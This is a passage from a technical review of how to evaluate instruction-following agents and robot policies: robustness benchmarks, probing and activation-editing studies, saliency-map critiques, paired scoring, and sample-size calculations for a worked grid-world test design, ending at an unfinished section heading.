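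In some tests, behaviour that counts as robust could be a mistake. *VIMA* (2022) tested a robot agent on prompts with randomly swapped words and attributed the agent's robustness to them to a pretrained language model. But a swap could change the task, and the agent would then be wrong to continue with the original one. The paper's test with an extra irrelevant object is easier to interpret because the task stays the same. Success in that test fell by 0.8 to 5.8 points across four levels of generalisation.

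Evidence from physical robots is more limited. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) observed that π0 and π0.5 performed inconsistently when the phrasing varied, but gave no separate figures for this. They also moved the objects between attempts, so phrasing may not have caused all of the variation in performance.

### Newer policies and a wider range of faults

Newer policies succeed more often under the changes in LIBERO-Plus. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called ABot-M0 on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes and, without training on the variants, in 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. The best of the ten policies in the 2025 tests scored 69.6%, also without training on the variants.

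The improvement was largest for starting poses, where ABot-M0 scored 60.8% and the best earlier policy scored 46.2%. ABot-M0 scored 83.9% on reworded instructions, but Ma and colleagues note that the results do not demonstrate understanding of all language variations. Each variant was tested in only one episode, which is too few to show whether the policy always fails on a variant or only occasionally.

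*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies on 22 perturbations, including faults in the robot's sensors and motors. Each perturbation had three strengths, and each perturbed episode was paired with a normal episode that had the same task and starting state. The policies' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% in normal episodes and from 40% to 63% in perturbed ones. π0.5 had the highest rate in both, at 97.0% and 62.7%.

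The next table shows what share of its normal success rate each policy retained, averaged over the seven policies. For example, a policy that falls from 90% to 45% retains 50%.

| Perturbation | What changes | Success retained (%) | Range across policies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A mask covers 10% to 40% of the image | 33 | 23–44 |
| Hand-position noise | The robot receives wrong readings of its hand's pose | 39 | 29–51 |
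| Motion blur | The image is blurred in one direction | 46 | 2–69 |
| Action delay | Commands arrive 1 to 5 steps late | 48 | 42–59 |
| Distracting instruction | The text has 1 to 3 extra clauses | 49 | 0.4–72 |
| Action dropout | The robot misses 5% to 20% of commands | 70 | – |
| Distracting object | The scene has 1 to 5 extra objects | 78 | – |

Averages hide large differences between policies. With one distracting clause, OpenVLA-OFT retained 0.5% of its success and AVA-VLA 1.6%, while the other five retained between 60% and 73%. OpenVLA-OFT can often succeed without an instruction, so it probably failed because the longer text was unfamiliar, not because it lacked information.

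The "ambiguous instruction" perturbation is a poor test of robustness. It removes details such as an object's colour or position but still requires the original goal. If the remaining words fit two objects, an agent that understands them cannot tell which is meant, while an agent that relies on a familiar scene may choose correctly. A high score could therefore result from relying on the scene. OpenVLA-OFT retained about 65% of its success in this test, almost the same as with paraphrases and typing errors.

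Some results also suggest a problem with the comparison between normal and perturbed episodes. TBD-VLA retained about 68% of its success under the mildest motion blur, and about the same under the strongest. If blur caused the initial loss, stronger blur should have caused a further loss, so some other difference between the two sets of episodes may have contributed. Running the perturbation software with its strength set to zero would test this.

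### Training on the perturbations

Fei and colleagues also tried to make a policy more robust by training it on altered scenes. They replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in scenes with changed lighting, textures, cameras and other factors, and kept over 20,000 recordings in which the task still succeeded. They fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on these recordings. The test used different textures and extra objects, and camera angles 5° away from those in training. The training data included no changed starting poses.

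| Factor in LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT before (%) | After training on altered scenes (%) | ABot-M0, no such training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 65.7 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 60.8 |
| Sensor noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| All variants | 67.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

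The camera score rose by 37 points to 92.8%, while the score for starting poses rose by 9 points and remained very low. After this training, the camera test resembles a test on new Procgen levels, because the policy has trained on this kind of change but not on the exact values. The camera score is good evidence that the policy will cope with similar camera positions, which may be all a factory needs, but much weaker evidence about changes the designers did not anticipate. The result for starting poses is a better guide to unanticipated changes, and it shows only limited transfer.

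The trained OpenVLA-OFT and ABot-M0 have almost the same total score, but ABot-M0 reached 80% without training on the perturbations, so its score is better evidence of robustness to unfamiliar changes. The trained OpenVLA-OFT would be the better choice for a robot whose camera often moves but whose arm always starts in the same pose.

Replaying old actions also limits what a policy can learn, because it produces useful examples only when those actions still work, as they do after a change of wallpaper. A moved target or a new starting pose usually requires different movements. Fei and colleagues left out moved targets because they could not generate reliable examples automatically.

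*RobustVLA* (2025), a related method, trains a policy to act consistently when its images or instructions are noisy. A policy could act consistently under noisy instructions by ignoring all instructions, so evaluators need to check a higher score on noisy instructions by also giving the policy a different instruction in the same scene.

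## Evidence from the agent's internal states

Success rates cannot show that an agent is interpretable, so researchers also look for evidence inside the agent, such as a record of which object it is heading for. Information can be readable in an agent's internal state without the agent using it. A car's fuel gauge can be accurate, for example, but moving the needle by hand does not change how far the car will go. To show that an agent uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the agent and see how its behaviour responds.

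### Reading the current sub-goal

*Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni, 2020) is the most direct attempt to make a BabyAI agent interpretable. The agent's instructions specify an order, as in "go to the green ball before go to the green box". Going to the box first ends the episode without a reward, so the agent cannot succeed by trying objects until one works. Harder levels add a third object, or ask the agent to visit an object "twice" or "thrice", with the objects changing places after each visit.

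The agent's memory is an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a list of numbers at every step. A linear probe uses these numbers to calculate a probability for each combination of colour and object type. The correct answer is the object the agent should visit next, which a program works out from the instruction and the visits so far. In the example, the correct answer is the green ball until the agent reaches it, and then the green box.

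The probe's error is part of the loss that training minimises:

L = L_PPO − β Σ_c y_c log p_c.

Here L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, p_c is the probe's probability for object c, y_c is 1 for the correct object and 0 for the others, and β sets the weight of the new term. The term adds 0.69β to the loss if the probe gives the correct object a probability of 0.5, and 0.01β if it gives a probability of 0.99. Training adjusts the memory as well as the probe, so it pushes the agent to store its sub-goal in a form that a linear probe can read.

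The probe consistently predicted the correct object on all four levels. Van der Meer and colleagues then recorded memory states from agents trained with and without the extra term, and trained a new probe on each set. The probe for agents trained with the term was more accurate. The paper shows these accuracies in charts without listing the values.

The next table gives success rates in percent, first for the ordinary agent and then for the agent trained with the probe. In the zero-shot tests, one object had a colour, type or both that the agent had not seen in training. The agent could still identify it by elimination, because it knew the other objects.

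| Level | Familiar objects | New colour | New type | New colour and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, "before" | 100 / 100 | 76 / 77 | 22 / 35 | 31 / 41 |
| Two objects, "before" or "after" | 100 / 100 | 67 / 68 | 12 / 25 | 14 / 40 |
| Two objects, with "twice" and "thrice" | 71 / 81 | 45 / 59 | 17 / 10 | 28 / 11 |
| Three objects | 98 / 98 | 48 / 54 | 7 / 24 | 13 / 33 |

The extra term did not reduce success with familiar objects. On the two simplest levels, it raised success with new types of object by 10 to 26 points but made almost no difference when only the colour was new. On the two complex levels, success with new types rose by 17 to 20 points with three objects and fell by 7 to 17 points with repeated visits, although Van der Meer and colleagues describe the results on these levels as comparable except for new colours. The standard deviation between training runs was as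 high as 14 points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

On both complex levels, the agents trained with the probe made fewer fatal mistakes but ran out of time more often. They avoided the familiar object but usually did not reach the unfamiliar one. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents knew the order of the visits. That is plausible, but knowing the order did not get them to the target. On the simplest levels, no score with a new type reached 50%, the success rate of an agent that visited the two objects in random order.

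In another version, the agents received the correct answer at most three times per episode. Their memory states were harder to read than those of agents that received it at every step, yet they did slightly better with new types of object (42% against 35% on the first level, and 33% against 25% on the second). The improvement in generalisation therefore does not seem to depend on how readable the memory is, and may come simply from the extra information in the labels.

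### What an accurate probe leaves open

The labels in this experiment describe what the agent should be pursuing, which can differ from what it is actually pursuing when it fails. If an agent is told to visit the green ball first but walks to the box, the probe might still output "green ball", because that was the correct answer in training. On the level with repeated visits, 10% of the probe-trained agents' episodes ended in a fatal mistake even with familiar objects. Checking the probe's output in those episodes would show whether it matches the object the agent is pursuing or the one in the instruction.

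The extra term also rewards the agent for storing the sub-goal even if the part of the network that chooses actions doesn't use it. Training could therefore produce a copy of the sub-goal that the probe can detect but that doesn't affect the agent's actions.

An accurate probe is still some evidence about the network if simpler explanations of its accuracy fail. In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used BabyAI's GoToLocal level to probe networks that had learned by imitation from a million of the bot's demonstrations. During testing, one "blindfolded" network received the instruction, the initial layout and its own past actions, but no later views of the room. A probe of this network identified the agent's current position correctly 99.5% of the time. The same kind of probe was correct only 10.2% of the time on an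 untrained network with random weights, so the accuracy did not come from the probe alone.

The results for objects depend more on which baseline the probe is compared with. When the probe had to reconstruct the colours in the whole room, it scored 67 out of 100, against 20 for the untrained network. But assuming that nothing had changed since the start of the episode scored 80. For the cells around the agent, which change as it moves, the probe scored 75 and the same assumption scored 23.

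Yun and colleagues also trained networks without instructions, and the colour score for the whole room fell to 21, about the same as with random weights. This makes sense because colours help to predict the bot's route only if the instruction mentions them. Language therefore affected what the network stored. However, the network may have planned its whole route at the start and not used the updated positions to choose its actions.

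### Editing a maze agent's target

An experimenter could test whether van der Meer's agent uses its stored sub-goal by shifting the memory state from the probe's pattern for "green ball" towards its pattern for "green box", while keeping the room and the instruction the same, and checking whether the agent turns to the box. The van der Meer study did not include this test, but other researchers have made similar edits to agents that take no instructions.

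Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the path to it forked from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them. A simple statistical model using only three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Behaviour alone therefore allows fairly good predictions, and an internal explanation is useful only if it improves on them.

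The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each of which is a 16 by 16 map of the maze. The researchers could see high values at the location of the cheese in eleven of them. They replaced the values in these eleven channels with values from a different maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels thus influence behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

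Changing a single one of the network's 32,768 values at this stage was often enough to send the agent towards another part of the maze. To measure this control, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each square. It averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Those numbers sound high, but at 0.695 per move, the probability of following a ten-step path exactly is under 3%. (The agent could also arrive by a detour.)

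Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. It was also harder to steer the agent to targets far from its route to the top right corner, which shows that its old habit of heading there still affected where it went.

Some edits worked in only one direction. The researchers calculated how the presence of cheese changed the network's activations, and subtracted this difference to make the agent less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. Anyone who had interpreted it as the strength of the agent's attraction to cheese would have wrongly predicted that adding it would make the agent more likely to head there.

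### Changing a Sokoban agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, both probed and edited an agent's internal activations. The agent plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 board, and its network has no built-in model of the game. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or that it never will. A second probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or that it never will. The probes are trained on what the agent went on to do, so they learn to predict its behaviour rather than the correct solution.

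Each probe used only 32 numbers from the matching position in the network, but was far more accurate than similar probes that read the board directly. The predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, as one would expect if it were using the time to plan.

For the edits, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates for edits to each layer of the network and, for comparison, for edits using random patterns of similar size.

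| Layer | Agent's route, probe's patterns (%) | Agent's route, random patterns (%) | Box's route, probe's patterns (%) | Box's route, random patterns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns are an important control because they redirected the agent in about 30% of cases. With only two routes, almost any disturbance that puts the agent off the short one may send it along the long one. The probe's patterns worked much better, especially in the third layer, and they changed the agent's route without preventing it from solving the level. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the information the probes read.

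Neither the maze agent nor the Sokoban agent takes instructions, so it remains open whether a sub-goal that comes from a sentence would guide an agent in the same way. These results show that this can be tested in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### A language model that edits barely steered

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result with the same approach in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They tested gpt-oss-20b in a text grid with a fixed layout and goal, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach the goal. Before the model began to reason, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key, and they located the model to within one cell in 95.5% of cases.

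The researchers then edited the model's internal state over the last twelve tokens (short pieces of text) of its reasoning. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. Replacing the whole state over those tokens with the state from another decision produced that decision's action in 20.8% of cases.

Editing the text of the reasoning was far more effective. The researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when the action it would eventually have taken had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

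The failed edits do not show that the model does not use the information that probes can read, because the probe at this point in the network measured how settled the model's choice was, while the edits tried to change which action it chose. Okcu and colleagues also caution that other edits they did not try might work.

Written reasoning clearly influences this model's actions, but it is an imperfect guide to how the model reaches a decision. In 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to an action, the model's preference had almost always settled before the commitment, typically 523 tokens earlier. In three failures, the model identified a direction as blocked in response to a separate query but still walked into the wall. Similarly, a model in the swap tests restated its new task and then did the old one.

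### Explanations drawn from saliency maps

Researchers often use saliency maps to explain agents that play from images. These maps highlight the parts of the image that most affect the agent's choice of action. One way to make one is to blur one small region at a time and record how much the network's output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning agents. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

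Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations by altering Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and the maps strongly highlight a gap in the wall. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at the gap. If the highlighting reflected this, it should have followed the gap when they moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. They did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so it may still have aimed at gaps, but the map was poor evidence that it did.

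In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps almost always highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then earned less reward, so it did depend on the score, perhaps because it had memorised a route and used the score to keep its place. However, the maps looked much the same whether the agent's reward fell a little or a lot, so they didn't show how the agent depended on the score.

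The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to stand out more on the map when they were close. Further tests showed that this pattern was mostly absent. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and highlighting were weak, and were positive for some of the five enemies and negative for others. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

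### Policies made of named concepts

An alternative is to build a policy from parts that people can read. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes iTRACE, a system in which a vision-language model lists the features that matter in a game and writes code to extract them from images. In a skiing game, these include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. A small network learns to reproduce the code's output quickly, and a decision tree trained by reinforcement learning chooses the actions. Each branch point compares one feature with a threshold, so a person can trace how the tree reached a decision.

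The tree receives only these features, so its decisions must come from them. But whether the features are named accurately still needs testing. A number labelled "position of the next gate" might track the gate in ordinary play only because it tracks something that usually appears beside it. Moving the gate on its own, as Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks, would show whether this is the case. A tree for an instructed agent would also need features for the content of the instruction, and with instructions as long as those in BossLevel, it might become too large to understand.

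### How small worlds help and mislead

Small symbolic worlds make internal measurements much easier to check. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues report that BabyAI's hand-written bot keeps a stack of sub-goals, so a program can check a probe's output against that stack at every step. In a real kitchen, a person would have to label video to provide the same check. Experimenters can also compare an edit to an agent's activations with a matching change to the world, as Mini and colleagues did by moving the cheese in a maze, to see how much the edit could have achieved.

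However, the sub-goals a task requires are not necessarily the ones an agent pursues. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a language model that succeeded in every episode of a game where it needed a key to open a door. When the key had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of episodes. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of episodes, compared with the roughly half expected if the key had no effect on its choice. A probe trained on the correct sub-goals would have no label for this tendency to pick up unneeded keys.

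The same problem affects any probe with a fixed list of answers. If Mini and colleagues had looked only for the position of the cheese, they would have missed the agent's tendency to head for the corner. In the zero-shot tests on BabyAI, the probe could not have learned to name the new object, because no label in training referred to it. It was therefore least useful when the agent wandered without reaching its target, which is when a person would most want an explanation.

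Some probes also depend on features of small worlds that larger ones lack. The Sokoban probes can read one square at a time because the agent's network keeps an 8 by 8 map that lines up with the board. A language model has no such map. Although Okcu's grid has only 39 open cells, the probe identified the exact cell in 34.8% of cases before the model reasoned. An agent that learns from a moving camera might also lack such a map.

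The number of possible sub-goals also grows quickly as the grammar expands. A probe needs only one output for each combination of colour and type when every instruction is to go to an object, but BabyAI's full grammar has tens of thousands of "put" commands. A probe for those would have to predict the action, the objects and their colours separately. Its accuracy on familiar commands would not show that it could predict new combinations, so it would need its own held-out split.

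## Designing a test set that matches the claim

Suppose a team has trained an agent to go to named objects in a grid world with balls, boxes and keys in six colours, which gives 18 possible goals. The team wants to claim that the agent uses both the colour word and the object word in "go to the red ball", and can combine them in ways it never practised. One small test set can rule out the main alternative explanations for a high score.

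### Rooms in which the words matter

If each room contains one object, the scene entropy is 0 bits, and an agent that cannot read the instruction may score 100%. Using four different objects, each equally often the target, raises the entropy to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The episode has to end when the agent first touches an object, because otherwise it could visit all four.

If each of the four objects in a room is the target a quarter of the time, an agent that ignores the instruction scores at most 25%. In a given room, it touches object i first with probability qᵢ, and the four probabilities add up to at most 1. Its success rate is therefore (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄) ÷ 4, whichever object it prefers.

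An agent that uses only the colour in the instruction can do much better. If the four objects are chosen at random from the 18 kinds, it succeeds 83% of the time, because the target is usually the only object of its colour. To prevent this, the team can cross two colours with two types, as in a red ball, a red box, a blue ball and a blue box. The table gives expected scores in percent for agents that move flawlessly and go to the nearest object that fits the words they use.

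| What the agent uses | One object | Four random objects | Two colours × two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Colour only | 100 | 83 | 50 |
| Type only | 100 | 63 | 50 |
| Both words | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The team also has to show that every task is possible, for example by having a hand-written bot complete it. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving systems that take instructions, did this using drivers with access to hidden information. For each scene, these drivers completed both alternative instructions under three random seeds.

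### Holding out six goals

The team now removes six goals from training: the red and blue balls, the green and purple boxes, and the yellow and grey keys. Every colour still occurs with two types, and every type with four colours, so the agent practises all nine words.

The held-out objects should not appear in training rooms at all, because the agent could learn to avoid objects that are present but never the target. Training rooms also need objects that share a colour, or the agent has little reason to learn the nouns. One solution is to use two colours in each room and include both familiar object types in each colour.

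A test room might hold a red ball, a blue ball, a red box and a blue box. Both balls are new combinations of colour and shape, so the agent cannot find the red ball simply by looking for the unfamiliar object. As a control, the team replaces the balls with keys in the same cells. The routes are the same but every object is now familiar, so a lower score with the balls is probably due to the new combinations.

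Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, because each value is familiar and only the combination is new. Their example is a policy trained in environments that vary either friction or gravity while the other stays fixed. Testing it with low friction and low gravity together is combinatorial interpolation, while testing it with friction below the training range would be extrapolation. In the grid world, a room with eight objects or an orange ball would require extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues consider a new value without a natural order, such as a new colour, the hardest case, because a standard agent has no reason to respond to it correctly. A good score on the six held-out goals therefore doesn't show that the agent can handle orange balls.

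### Two instructions for every layout

The agent plays each layout twice, for example with "go to the red ball" and then "go to the blue ball". The pair counts as a success only if both runs succeed. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic agent that ignores the instruction touches the same object both times, so it never completes a pair. An agent that chooses at random completes one pair in 16.

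The two instructions should differ in colour in half of the layouts and in type in the other half. An agent that uses only colours and happens to prefer balls would complete every pair with a red ball and a blue ball, but fail every pair with a red ball and a red box.

The idea comes from tests of language models. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) groups nearly identical questions that have different answers and gives a model credit only if it answers every question in the group correctly.

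You and colleagues apply the same rule to driving. Let S be the share of single runs that succeed and P the share of pairs. Then

S − P = ½ × (share of layouts in which exactly one run succeeds).

A car that always turns left scores 50% on individual instructions (S) and 0% on pairs (P) when each pair has one instruction to turn left and one to go straight. If S is 90%, P must be between 80% and 90%, so paired scoring adds little for an agent that almost always succeeds. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives the range of consistency possible at each level of accuracy.

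Paired scoring is most informative when single runs succeed moderately often. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used paired scoring to test simulated robots. A policy called Motus succeeded in 40% of single runs but succeeded in both runs for only one of 40 pairs. If success in each run had been independent of the other, it would have completed about six pairs.

Li and colleagues also gave robots an instruction for every candidate object in a scene. Ten policies followed all the instructions in 3.9% of 1,000 starting states, less than the 16% expected from choosing at random. In 68% of the states, they moved the same object whatever the instruction. A GPT-6 agent followed every instruction in 44 of 50 states, so the tasks were possible. In scenes with a single fixed instruction, success depended heavily on whether the policies already preferred the target. They succeeded 77% of the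 time when the target was the smaller of two blocks, which they preferred, and 1.2% of the time when it was a block on a plate.

For the driving task, You et al. report that 93.2% of successful runs had no successful partner, but this is weak evidence that the systems ignored their instructions. No system in their main simulated test succeeded in more than about 12% of single runs. If a system succeeds in 8% to 12% of runs and its failures are independent, 88% to 92% of its successes will lack a successful partner, even if it tries to follow every instruction.

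The team should record which object the agent touches, to distinguish ignoring an instruction from failing to carry it out. Touching the same object in both runs suggests that the instruction made no difference, while running out of time suggests a problem with navigation. The two runs should use the same random seeds, as in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026). The team should also clear the agent's memory between runs and randomise which instruction comes first, as *SCAP* (2026) describes for robots.

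### Blank instructions, rewordings, a rule and a viewpoint

A third run of each layout uses a blank instruction. No object is correct, so the team records only where the agent goes. *InstructMove* (2026) likewise argues that robot actions without a valid target should not count as successes. If the agent usually goes to the nearest object, the team can check whether its mistakes with normal instructions also take it to the nearest object.

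The rewordings should suit the agent's training. "Go to the ball that is red" is a fair test for any agent that knows the words, but "Go to the crimson sphere" is fair only if the agent has met "crimson" and "sphere", perhaps through a pretrained language model. The team should apply paired scoring here too, because an agent that ignores its instruction can also behave the same way under every wording. You et al. used three wordings of each driving instruction, and no system in their main simulated test completed both runs of a pair under all three.

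To test a changed rule, the team can add two equally long routes to the target, one across yellow floor and one across grey. An extra sentence specifies which colour ends the episode. The agent plays the layout once with each version of the sentence. An agent that ignores the sentence takes the same route both times and fails once. In training, only the other four colours are traps, so the test uses a familiar rule with a new value. To test a new kind of rule, the team could use a rule that the agent can cross yellow floor only from the north, provided that training included no rules about direction.

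Testing a change of viewpoint requires more care. If an agent trained with a view of the cells ahead were tested with a view of the whole room from above, its input would be unlike anything in training, so failure would be weak evidence about how well it understood the instruction. It is fairer to train the same design again with the other view and compare the results, which are then evidence about the design rather than about one trained agent. Hill and colleagues found that changing the view in this way can change how well a design generalises.

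### How many episodes

Suppose the team wants to know whether its agent, at 90%, is really better than another at 85%. If the two agents play separate sets of episodes, each needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 gives a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. So

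n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680 episodes per agent.

Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 trials per policy, and distinguishing 90% from 88% takes over 3,800. For 60% against 70%, *Physical AI* (2026) gives 356 trials per policy, and the formula used here gives 353.

The two runs in a pair share a layout, so they are not independent. The sample size, n, for paired scores is therefore the number of layouts, and 680 layouts require 1,360 runs. If both the agent and the environment are deterministic, repeating a layout with the same instruction adds no information.

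Fewer layouts may be enough if both agents play the same ones. Let d be the share of layouts in which exactly one agent succeeds, and δ the difference between their success rates. The number of layouts is then about

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² ÷ δ².

For a difference of five points, the formula gives about 310 layouts if the agents' results differ in 10% of them and about 630 if they differ in 20%. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, estimates 600 to 1,500 for the same difference. For a difference of 20 points, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57. The formula also applies to one agent under two conditions, such as the rooms with balls and their controls with keys.

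The six held-out goals allow six combinations of objects in a room, such as red and blue balls with red and blue boxes. Using 120 layouts of each combination gives 720 in total. At a success rate near 90%, the margin of error is about ±2 points for the whole set and ±5 points for each combination. With only ten episodes per task, it would be about ±19 points, according to *RoboLab* (2026).

These numbers are easy to reach in a grid world. The normal instructions, the controls, the rewordings and the changed rule take 1,440 runs each, and the blank instruction takes 720. The total is 6,480 runs, less than 1% of the about a million episodes that early BabyAI agents needed to learn GoToLocal.

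### How many trained agents

If the team plans to use one particular agent, 720 layouts may be enough. A claim about the training method needs several agents trained from different random seeds. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of σ, and the team tests each of m agents on n layouts, the standard error of the average is approximately

√(σ² ÷ m + p(1 − p) ÷ (m × n)).

More layouts reduce only the second term. In one BabyAI experiment described earlier, σ was about 11 points. With one agent and 720 layouts, the standard error would be 11.1 points, and a million layouts would only reduce it to 11.0. With ten agents, it would fall to 3.5.

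Detecting a five-point difference between two methods would take about 76 trained agents per method if the standard deviation σ is 11 points, but about six if it is 3. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain how to choose the number of agents and warn that standard tests can misstate the risk of error when the tests' assumptions fail.

Small numbers of training runs have misled researchers before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with identical settings and different seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, their results differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If the groups had been labelled as different algorithms, researchers might have concluded that one algorithm was better.

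Reported margins of error often leave out the variation between training runs. In *Agentick*, for example, Berseth and colleagues calculated the margin for each PPO network from 25 test episodes. That margin applies only to the network tested, and a network from a second training run could score well outside it.

### Procedural generation and controlled factors

The team could have avoided most of these decisions by generating rooms at random and testing on new ones. Kirk and colleagues argue against relying on this approach alone. When a random seed determines everything about a level, the experimenter can choose only how many seeds to use in training. Testing on held-out seeds then rules out memorisation of the training levels but little else. If the score drops, the experimenter has to label the levels or take the generator apart to tell whether new colours, longer routes or more objects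 caused it. The experimenter also can't easily verify that a test combination was absent from training.

Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 use procedural generation. The survey lists RTFM, Crafter and MiniGrid as purely procedural, while BabyAI also lets experimenters directly control some factors.

Supporters of procedural generation worry more that a test will include too little variation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, argues that coping with an endless variety of levels is harder and more relevant than overfitting to a few fixed ones. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019) cites agents that learned to play Capture the Flag in Quake III on generated maps and could cope with variations in the maps and the number of players. Random generation can also produce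 situations that nobody thought to list, which a controlled test would miss because it covers only the factors its designers chose.

Kirk and colleagues accept much of this. They think that testing on held-out seeds should be the minimum standard in reinforcement learning, and that generation is often the only practical way to produce enough variety. They object to generators that don't expose their settings. *C-Procgen* (2023) supports this objection, because it added explicit control to Procgen's existing games. Avalon was built with such controls, and Albrecht and colleagues note that experimenters can use them to test small shifts or to combine several tasks in one world.

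A mixture of controlled and generated factors is therefore best for testing most claims about instructions, as Kirk and colleagues also recommend. In the worked example, the team controls the colours, types, held-out goals and choice of target because the claim is about those. A generator places the objects and the agent, since the claim should hold wherever they are.

### What the design costs

Rooms with two balls and two boxes in matching colours are artificial. In a real kitchen, the scene often suggests what to do, and a robot that relies on such cues may be useful. The test set includes only cases where the robot needs the instruction, so its score is a poor estimate of how often a robot would succeed in ordinary use. Someone who needs that estimate should also test in ordinary scenes.

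Realistic tests make failures harder to explain. Guo and colleagues simplified the objects and movements in *RoboFollow* so that clumsy handling would not be mistaken for a misunderstood instruction. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the results transfer to more complex tasks. In their small trial on a real robot, success fell from 20 of 40 attempts with familiar instructions to 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets mixed picking and stacking differently, so some of the drop may be due to a difference in difficulty. A grid world can match the tasks exactly across the two sets, but it leaves out the cameras and motors a real robot depends on.

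Published tests also lose value when developers train on them. Guo and colleagues warn that training on *RoboFollow*'s test layouts would invalidate the split. *Agentick* has separate training seeds, but its test seeds are public, so anyone can reproduce a result or train on the test episodes. The organisers of a Procgen competition held back four new games for scoring, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

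For the worked example, an evaluator could draw a new set of held-out goals for each evaluation. There are 90 ways to hold out one type for each colour and two colours for each type. The developers would have to retrain their agent for each new set, so this suits claims about a method better than claims about a finished agent. If the agent contains a pretrained language model, holding out goals also doesn't ensure that the word combinations are new to it, since "red ball" is common in ordinary text. Invented colour names, taught during training, would be a better test of new combinations.

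Developers can also train for the test format without using the test layouts. *Cartender* (2026) describes a driving policy that learned from several alternative drives for each recorded scene. It completed 57% of paired manoeuvres, more than twice as many as a policy that learned only from the recorded drives. This is a real improvement if users need the car to follow different instructions in the same scene. But after such training, a high paired score is weaker evidence about other kinds of instruction, so the held-out goals are still necessary.

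### The least evidence for each claim

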